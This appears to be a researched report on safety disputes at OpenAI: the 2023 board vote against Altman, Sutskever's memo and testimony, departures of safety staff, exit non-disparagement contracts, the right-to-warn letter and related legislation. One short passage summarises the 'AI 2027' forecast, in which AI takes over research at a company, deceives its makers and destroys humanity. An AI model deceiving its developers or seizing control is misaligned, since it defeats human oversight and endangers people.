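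Since October, OpenAI has moved more of the checking to outsiders. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules that cover disputes and publication. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that the company now also asks for "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed, and accepts that they slow its releases. Outside assessors can't delay a launch either, but they can publish, which OpenAI's own testers usually could not do without leaving.

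Altman went further on 30 November and called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. Without an agreement on such limits, its executives can still use the 2025 clause that lets them relax a safeguard when a rival has none, unless the framework revision they promised in August removes it.

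## The board vote to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's executives make the final decision on most safety matters, but the board can dismiss them. Of the six safety and policy leaders who left, only Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, ever sat on the board. If formal position was enough to change OpenAI's direction, he should have been able to change it. In November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed Altman, but Altman was chief executive again within days.

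### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for "at least a year" before the vote, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He told OpenAI's lawyer that "planning" was the wrong word, because removal had not been feasible for most of that time. He had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left the board in quick succession, though by 2025 he could not remember which ones had left or why.

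The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent. If dismissal took a simple majority, it needed four votes. Unless Altman or Brockman voted for it, Sutskever and all three independent directors had to agree.

Sutskever at one point supported asking Helen Toner, one of the four directors who later voted Altman out, to leave the board. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and talked to Altman about asking her to leave. Without her, the other three could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman, but a single new director on Altman's side would have tied the vote at three each. This risk gave the four a reason to move quickly.

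Toner's account of how it began is consistent with his. She testified that a starting point was Sutskever contacting her to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often that year, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

### The memo

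After some of these conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He prepared a 52-page memo and sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman because he felt that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

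On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He said in his deposition that he had thought Altman should be fired. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, including those about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked Sutskever how he had checked several of the claims.

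| Claim | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Why Altman had left Y Combinator, a startup investor he once ran | Murati, passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Did not ask Lightcap |
| How Brockman had left the payments company Stripe | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| That Altman retaliated against Murati for giving him feedback | Murati's screenshots | Did not ask Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between the two |
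| That Altman told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own dealings with Altman | Knew at least his own half first-hand |

Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew, the research executive who later relayed refusals of computing power. He never discussed with the directors whether they did. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

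These are serious faults in a memo meant to end someone's career, and the claims about earlier employers were little better than gossip. The main accusation held up better. Murati knew first-hand how Altman treated her, and she repeated the substance of the accusation under oath in 2026, testifying that he had pitted executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Checking her claims might have removed the memo's weakest pages without changing its conclusion.

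Sutskever also had a personal stake. The colleague in the table's last row was evidently Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of pitting Pachocki against him. An independent director reading that page would have had to consider whether it described a dishonest chief executive, two researchers competing for the same territory, or both.

Under a heading in the memo that set Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei against Brockman and himself, Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In the deposition, he said he didn't know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. If published accounts of the founders' motives are right, Sutskever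 and Amodei both came to distrust Altman's leadership, but they had not been allies while they worked together.

None of the accusations on the first page is about safety. Sutskever connected them to safety when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 11 May 2026. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. Toner likewise described a pattern of behaviour related to honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight. The argument makes sense, since a chief executive who misinforms his directors can get around almost any instruction they give him. But because the vote was about who should run the company, it did not test whether a director could win a particular safety measure, such as more computing power for his team or a longer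 review of a new model.

Reports differ on how long he spent preparing. Reuters wrote that he gathered evidence for about a year, while *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he did so for months. In the deposition, he said that he had considered the removal for a year and had put the screenshots together when the directors asked for them. If the deposition is right, he prepared the evidence quickly after a long wait.

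### The dismissal and its reversal

The board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and also removed Brockman as a director. Sutskever personally told Altman, according to Fortune (2023). In its public statement, which The Verge (2026) quoted, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

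Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had expected them to cheer. He denied this in the deposition, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". The staff protested, and the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

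That disagreement weakened the board more than any gap in the memo. The executives were threatening the directors with the loss of the company. Such a threat works only on people who can't accept that loss, and Sutskever couldn't, although Toner apparently could.

The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had proposed to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. Sutskever testified that he had stayed off the internet for most of that weekend and did not know about the proposal at first. Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

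On Monday, Sutskever, who was still on the board, changed sides. He wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). At the trial, he said he had supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reported that he called this reversal a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass. Wang applies the phrase to the dismissal, but Sutskever's explanation fits the reversal better.

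Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested a financial motive by asking whether Sutskever had worried that weekend about losing his shares in OpenAI. Sutskever said he had not. On his lawyer's instructions, he would not say in the deposition what the shares had been worth, but at the trial he valued them at about $7 billion. Nobody can verify what he was thinking, but fear for the company or for his shares would have led him to act the same way.

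Sutskever's change of mind was not enough to bring Altman back. Three of the four remaining directors had not changed sides, so the dismissal still had a majority on the board. Those three gave way later that week, and Sutskever voted for the reinstatement. He, Toner and McCauley all lost their seats.

Microsoft also had a say in the new board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for a board under a reinstated Altman and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. One of the 14 later joined. Nadella called these suggestions and denied demanding Altman's return. Musk's lawyers called him instrumental in that return, which helped their case against Microsoft. Fortune had reported at the time that investors led by Microsoft pushed for the changes. In 2019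 OpenAI had reserved its most sensitive votes for directors without a financial stake, but four years later its largest investor was helping to choose the directors.

### The talks with Anthropic

That same weekend, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over the combined company. Sutskever did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. As Sutskever remembered it, the Anthropic group was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions lasted "extremely briefly". He did not know what the obstacles were.

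The Information pointed out that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and, when asked why, said only that he did not want a merger. He told the jury that he had not been excited about merging OpenAI with another company. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Within about two days of dismissing Altman, the four directors were divided over who should replace him.

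Eddy used her questions to link Toner to Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker connected with Holden Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever confirmed the marriage but was vaguer about the rest. These ties may explain how the two sides got in touch so quickly, but they aren't evidence that anyone had planned a merger before the vote.

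Amodei had no seat on OpenAI's board when he worked there, and the conditions that Sutskever attributed to him would have given him control only of its research. Three years after leaving, he was discussing taking over the whole company. This was possible only because he had built a rival company capable of running OpenAI, though the offer lasted a day or two and came from directors who were about to lose their positions.

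### Altman's reply and the verdict

Altman testified the day after Sutskever. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Wang reported that he denied trying to deceive the board, blamed some of the trouble on misunderstandings, and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that had blindsided him, and that he said the board had given little justification beyond claiming he had been less than forthcoming.

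Altman had reason to complain about the procedure. Sutskever had deliberately kept the memo from him, so he had no chance to answer it before the vote. He might have corrected the claims that Sutskever never checked, but he might also have stopped the vote, as Sutskever feared.

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. Taylor joined the board after the dismissal, so he could not vouch for what Altman told the directors before it. He and the economist Larry Summers had led a special committee that investigated the dismissal, and Altman kept his job afterward. The law firm the committee hired interviewed Sutskever. He had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but he said he had been too far removed to judge the investigation.

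Sutskever and Murati had both founded AI companies, so neither was a neutral witness. But Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI's shares and believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Publicly calling its chief executive a liar went against both interests, which makes that part of his testimony more credible. His criticism of the other directors is easier to discount, because it shifted some of the blame away from him and suited OpenAI.

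On 18 May 2026, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They deliberated for less than two hours. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk was not suing over whether Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of the claim was a question of fact.

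### Whether better preparation would have changed the result

Sutskever blamed the failure partly on how the board handled it. He said in the deposition that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and told the court it had also accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to be candid about. Sutskever's complaint is less convincing because he had sat on the board since at least 2019 and had been thinking about this decision for a year.

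The directors made several avoidable mistakes. They could have interviewed the people named in the memo, given the staff and Microsoft a documented explanation on the Friday, and chosen an interim chief executive who supported the decision. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", so he may have mistaken her complaints for support. The directors should at least have agreed on who would run OpenAI and how much damage they were prepared to accept, which they could have done in secret.

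Most of the other preparations would have given the plan away. If the directors had interviewed half a dozen executives, Altman would probably have heard about it by the end of the week. He and Brockman were both directors, and he could have lobbied D'Angelo or McCauley, or pressed for a new director to join. Warning Microsoft carried a similar risk, because Nadella wanted OpenAI stable and was in close contact with Altman after the dismissal. Sutskever chose secrecy because he thought the vote would not happen otherwise. He may have been right, in which case he could not have both prepared well and held the vote.

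There is also evidence that a stronger case would not have persuaded the people who mattered. Murati knew the memo's evidence better than anyone, since most of it came from her, and she still wanted Altman to stay. If she found his behaviour acceptable, engineers who had never worked closely with him would probably not have been stricter. But she asked the board for a fuller justification, which suggests she might have accepted a good one. She also feared that the company would fall apart, and a planned succession could have made that less likely.

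Microsoft's offer was a harder problem, because Microsoft could have made it however good the memo was. The agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of the returns of staff and investors may have protected the directors from lawsuits, but they couldn't make anyone keep working for OpenAI. Once Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues together, the staff could leave without giving up their work or their boss. The employees who could threaten to leave together supported Altman.

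Better preparation would probably have made the dismissal more likely to last, perhaps much more likely. But the dismissal would still have needed directors willing to watch much of the company leave, and Sutskever was not. By 2025 he had come to think that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would most likely be very good at handling power, much like a politician. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get there, but worth trying.

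Sutskever could try to remove Altman only once, because he lost his board seat within days. A director who lost a vote on a budget or a release date would normally keep his seat and could raise the matter again at the next meeting. Most of those who later spoke to Fortune about the computing power for Sutskever's team said it became harder to get after the vote. He stayed on OpenAI's payroll for another six months. Metz (2024) reported his departure in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Sutskever said in the deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company, a reason unrelated to Altman.

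## Resigning and speaking out

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 with a polite farewell post expressing confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn reported. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week and said publicly that the company was neglecting safety. Leaving let critics like Leike speak more freely, and some of them took jobs at a competitor, but they lost whatever say they had in OpenAI's decisions.

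### Who left in 2024, and why

| When | Who | Reason given | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | Disliked releasing products first and fixing them afterwards | No employer named |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-May | Ilya Sutskever | A new idea that suited a new company | Safe Superintelligence |
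| Mid-May | Jan Leike | Long disagreement with the leadership over priorities | Anthropic |
| August | John Schulman | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic |
| October | Miles Brundage | Wanted more time, independence and freedom to publish | Independent policy research |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | Saw no place left at OpenAI for her research | A break |

Only Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike directly blamed OpenAI's conduct. Schulman said in his announcement that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that the company's leaders had been committed to it, which makes it hard to count his exit as a protest. OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over an alleged leak.

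Leike's criticism carried the most weight, because he had run alignment research for about three years. He published it on 17 May in a series of posts on X, many of which appear in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they "finally reached a breaking point", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society, so his criticism covered near-term precautions as well as his own team's long-range research.

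Leike's only example was the shortage of computing power. He didn't name a launch that should have waited or a safeguard that OpenAI had dropped, so his posts were hard to check and easy to answer in general terms. According to NBC Los Angeles, Altman expressed regret at Leike's departure and acknowledged that OpenAI still had a lot to do. News that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team came out the same day as the posts. Later that month, the company set up its Safety and Security Committee. If the posts helped bring this about, the committee is the most that Leike's resignation visibly achieved inside OpenAI.

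In 2023, before he resigned, Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" by spending more on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving its models. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Altman claimed to agree but that nothing much changed. In his resignation email in April 2024, he warned that neither the world nor OpenAI was ready and that the company was "rushing forward regardless".

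His standard for readiness was unusually demanding. He put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Anyone who believes that will find almost any AI company reckless. But OpenAI had hired him to forecast AI progress, so his alarm came partly from his job. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and learned useful things, but that he should have left before the November 2023 board crisis, when he was already considering it.

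### Counting the people who left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that nearly half had left, leaving about 16. He said the departures were not coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

Goldman did not explain how Kokotajlo had counted. Her article names ten people who left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and seven other researchers. Kokotajlo, Saunders and the two dismissed researchers bring the total to 14, the number missing. That could be a coincidence, since other people with related jobs, such as the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, also left that spring. If the first 14 are the right ones, at least two had not given up, because OpenAI fired them.

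Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI, and he acknowledged that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models. Some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. His figures don't include how many new people OpenAI had hired for such work, or how many other employees had left in the same months. Still, ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the loss. At a hypothetical annual turnover rate of 15%, a group of 30 would lose four or five people in a year, about a third of the number Kokotajlo reported.

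OpenAI did not dispute the numbers. It did not comment before publication, but the next day it sent Goldman a statement saying it was proud of its track record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". It had used the same sentence in June to answer an open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise. Some prominent researchers would not have found the departures alarming. Goldman cited Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who regarded AI's threat to humanity as overhyped and AGI as decades away.

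Kokotajlo also said that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage made a milder complaint about the same thing two months later. Both men had worked on governance and policy, and they left six months apart. Kokotajlo also accused Altman and Brockman of "consolidating power" after the board crisis, but he was less well placed to judge this, and he admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

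### The exit contracts

Until May 2024, outsiders had heard few complaints from people who had left OpenAI, in part because of a contract. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits and that vested, or became theirs, over time. For many employees, these were worth millions of dollars. Departing employees received a separation letter stating that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. The blogger Hasnain quotes the wording from documents that the news site Vox obtained.

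OpenAI's release of claims went much further than a normal one, in which the two sides give up the right to sue each other. Kelsey Piper of Vox, whose description Willison quotes, had seen the agreement and reported that it barred former employees from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Business Insider quoted a California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called the arrangement "egregious and unusual".

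The secrecy clause made the other terms more effective. Employees who had signed couldn't warn their colleagues, so each person learned the terms at the last moment, under a deadline. OpenAI also controlled when staff could sell their units, and according to the LessWrong log, owning units mattered less than having permission to sell them.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. In a comment on a forum post by simeon_c, who wanted donors to reimburse Kokotajlo, he explained that he had wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, but he took on no new ones. He estimated that the equity he gave up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued it at roughly $1.7 million. When readers of the post asked whether the sacrifice had been worth it, he said he didn't know.

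Vox published Piper's first report on Friday, 17 May, the day of Leike's posts, and OpenAI gave way within a week.

| Date in May 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | Vox describes the agreement, and OpenAI says it will not take equity from people who refuse to sign |
| 18 | Altman apologises on X and invites worried former employees to contact him |
| 22 | Vox publishes leaked documents, and Altman and other executives answer staff questions at a meeting |
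| 23 | OpenAI tells former employees that they keep their vested units whether or not they signed, and drops the non-disparagement clause from its standard contract |

OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was freeing a majority of its past employees. Senior employees, whose accounts would be the most valuable, are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause.

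This is the clearest case of former staff forcing OpenAI to change a policy, though they didn't do it alone. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to talk, Vox revealed the documents, and current employees confronted executives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes the meeting on the 22nd. Those employees had a strong personal interest, because each of them would have faced the same contract on leaving. A demand that every engineer shares for financial reasons is much easier to win than a request for more safety research. The change also cost OpenAI little, since by its own account it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

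That defence is weak because the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never cancelled any units. Suppose, with invented figures, that a departing researcher had $2 million in vested units and thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she criticised it. Her expected loss from speaking out would be $200,000, and most people would keep quiet to avoid it.

### What Altman knew

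In his apology, Altman wrote that the clause should never have appeared in any document, that he "did not know this was happening", and that the team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Kokotajlo left around the time the team caught it, so his refusal may have drawn attention to the clause.

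The leaked documents made Altman's and Kwon's accounts harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that threatened former employees' equity. According to Business Insider, Altman's signature was on incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023. Kwon's was on the separation letter with the 60-day rule.

The evidence against Kwon is stronger than the evidence against Altman. The separation letter stated the condition in one plain sentence that is difficult to miss when signing. Incorporation papers are long, and chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare for them, so Altman's signature shows that he approved the terms but doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Altman may also have chosen his words narrowly, a possibility raised in the LessWrong log. He could have known that departing employees were signing promises of silence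 and meant only that he hadn't known about the threat to their vested equity.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, did not accept the apology. In a court declaration in April 2025, he wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge of the exit practices and his involvement in them, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was at OpenAI when the story broke, but he was working for Anthropic, a competitor, when he made the declaration. His charge resembles the one in Sutskever's memo, and in both cases the evidence that Altman made misleading statements is stronger than the evidence of his intent.

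The contracts also limit what anyone can conclude about the years before 2024. The provision was already in force when Anthropic's founders left, but it is not public whether they signed such agreements. If some did, that could help explain why accounts of their departure are so sparse and contradictory. Friendly farewell messages from before 23 May 2024, including Sutskever's, are weak evidence that the writers were content. Schulman, Brundage and Campbell left later, under the new rules, so their milder explanations deserve more trust.

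### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies developing the most advanced AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

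The signatories argued that AI companies know things about the dangers of their systems that the public doesn't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies should not enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, or retaliate against critics by withholding vested pay.
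2. Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets.
4. Companies should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle 12 days earlier. On the second, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new safety committee. The signatories wanted a route to people the company doesn't employ, so a company hotline was not what they had in mind. The fourth principle was the hardest to accept because it would let each employee judge when the company's internal procedures had failed, and some would judge badly. The signatories tried to limit this risk by accepting that,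 once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should use it first. OpenAI did not commit to the fourth principle in its reply.

The open letter had more effect in Washington. Some whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' dealings with investors, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Charles Grassley obtained a letter they wrote to the commission's chairman. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, citing the open letter and the rushed tests of GPT-4o. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees had asked its permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. In May 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

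California went further with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects only employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which makes part of the second principle a legal duty for OpenAI. The signatories can claim some credit, but other people were also pressing for such rules.

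### SB 1047

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also had whistleblower protections, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed it. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders replied in a letter that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its AI safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". Goldman names the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, as the letter's recipient, while The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* names Newsom.

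Kokotajlo described OpenAI's opposition as a betrayal of "the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, as he understood it, companies would test for the long-term risks of AGI and promise how they would respond when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments would then use those voluntary promises as a template for law. If he was right, safety staff expected voluntary rules like the Preparedness Framework to become compulsory, which helps to explain why they put so much work into them.

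The letter didn't change OpenAI's position or the outcome. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic had supported the bill with some reservations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's policy staff could have argued internally for the same position and lost without anyone outside hearing about it. Anthropic's founders could take their position publicly as a company, though that didn't prevent the veto.

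### The brief in the Musk case

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had represented the right-to-warn group without charge, filed the request. The brief was a chance to tell the court from experience, as Musk's lawyers could not, why the nonprofit's control had mattered to people deciding where to work.

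Less than a month later, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, as the twelve former employees had wanted. The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors dates from the revised plan. But OpenAI attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the restructuring and could take OpenAI to court. Former employees could embarrass the company but lacked that authority. Their brief probably did no more than make it easier for officials to insist on nonprofit control.

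### AI 2027

Kokotajlo published his best-known work since leaving OpenAI that same month. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research at a leading company. In one of its two endings, the AI deceives its makers and eventually wipes out humanity, and in the other the developers slow down in time to keep control.

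No decision at OpenAI and no law can plausibly be traced to Kokotajlo's public forecast. It is useful as evidence because it contrasts with his old job. OpenAI had asked him to forecast AI progress, and his warnings to Altman changed little. After leaving, he could give much the same forecast to anyone who wanted to read it, without a communications department deciding whether it was appropriate. But he lost access to unpublished results, and a forecaster's information goes out of date quickly.

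### Moving to Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his posts. He announced that his new team would work on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, weak-to-strong generalisation and automating alignment research, an agenda close to the Superalignment team's. Schulman followed in August, so OpenAI had lost two successive heads of alignment to the same competitor in about three months.

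These moves helped the research survive and may have given Anthropic a better chance of building safe systems, but they didn't visibly change OpenAI. The company did not recreate the Superalignment team to win people back, and it closed the AGI Readiness team that autumn. Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice fits these months well, because each departure left the remaining staff with fewer senior allies. Anthropic could hire Leike only because its founders had left OpenAI, so they deserve part of the credit for what he did next.

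### Speaking out without leaving

Employees still at OpenAI had been much more cautious. Four of them signed the right-to-warn letter, all anonymously. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of any company who signed by name.

By July 2026, staff still employed in the industry had published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on the speed of AI development, and OpenAI had endorsed it. In 2024 the company had answered its critics with a stock statement, but now it publicly agreed with a view its own employees were promoting. The staff behind the letter could also keep raising the subject at work, which Leike and Kokotajlo could not do after resigning.

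An endorsement commits a company to little, though, when the request covers a whole industry, because the company can favour slowing down together and carry on until the others agree. OpenAI did pause some training within weeks, but it gave as its reasons its early tests of Astra and the Hugging Face attack, which happened in the same month as the letter. The letter may have made a pause easier to propose inside the company, but it can't be shown to have caused one.

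The endorsement also did not settle how safe it was for individuals to criticise OpenAI. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, and it disagrees with one of them, Tomek Korbak, about whether their safety concerns were the reason. Unless more details come out, colleagues thinking of speaking up have to guess which account is true, and those with a salary and unsold shares at stake are likely to be cautious.

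## Whether the founders would have had more influence

After 2020, most of the people who pressed OpenAI on safety had to ask others for staff, computing power or time, and they resigned one by one. The founders of Anthropic worked as a group and ran some of the departments that later safety leaders had to ask for these, so they would have had more bargaining power had they stayed. But they had already bargained with Altman before they left, and accounts of that quarrel are the most direct evidence of what more bargaining would have achieved.

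### What the founders had to bargain with

Dario Amodei spent about five years at OpenAI, the last couple of them as vice president of research. In a November 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalled that he and Sutskever had set the research direction, and that he and his collaborators, many of whom later co-founded Anthropic, had driven it from 2018 to 2020. His sister Daniela ran safety and policy. Together they could have proposed a safety rule, put researchers to work on it and written the public explanation. By contrast, the vice president of research told Leike's team that it could not have more chips.

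The founders were also a much larger share of the company than any later group of safety leaders. Eight people were about 8% of OpenAI's staff in 2019, when it had about 100 employees, but 1% by November 2023 and half a percent a year later. In 2020 OpenAI's only commercial product ran on GPT-3, which several of the founders had built, so losing them all at once would have hurt the business.

The founders also had a family tie to the board through Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, who was one of its eight members in 2019. He would probably have had to stay out of any decision about her job. None of the six safety and policy leaders who left in 2024 is known to have had a similar tie.

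The best-known account of a demand by the founders is in Sutskever's memo, which says that Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever admitted that he did not know the exact conditions, and OpenAI's lawyer did not ask who had told him about them or when Amodei had set them. Murati was the source of another claim in the same part of the memo, that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against her. The deposition therefore establishes that Sutskever believed the story, but not that Dario Amodei made exactly this demand.

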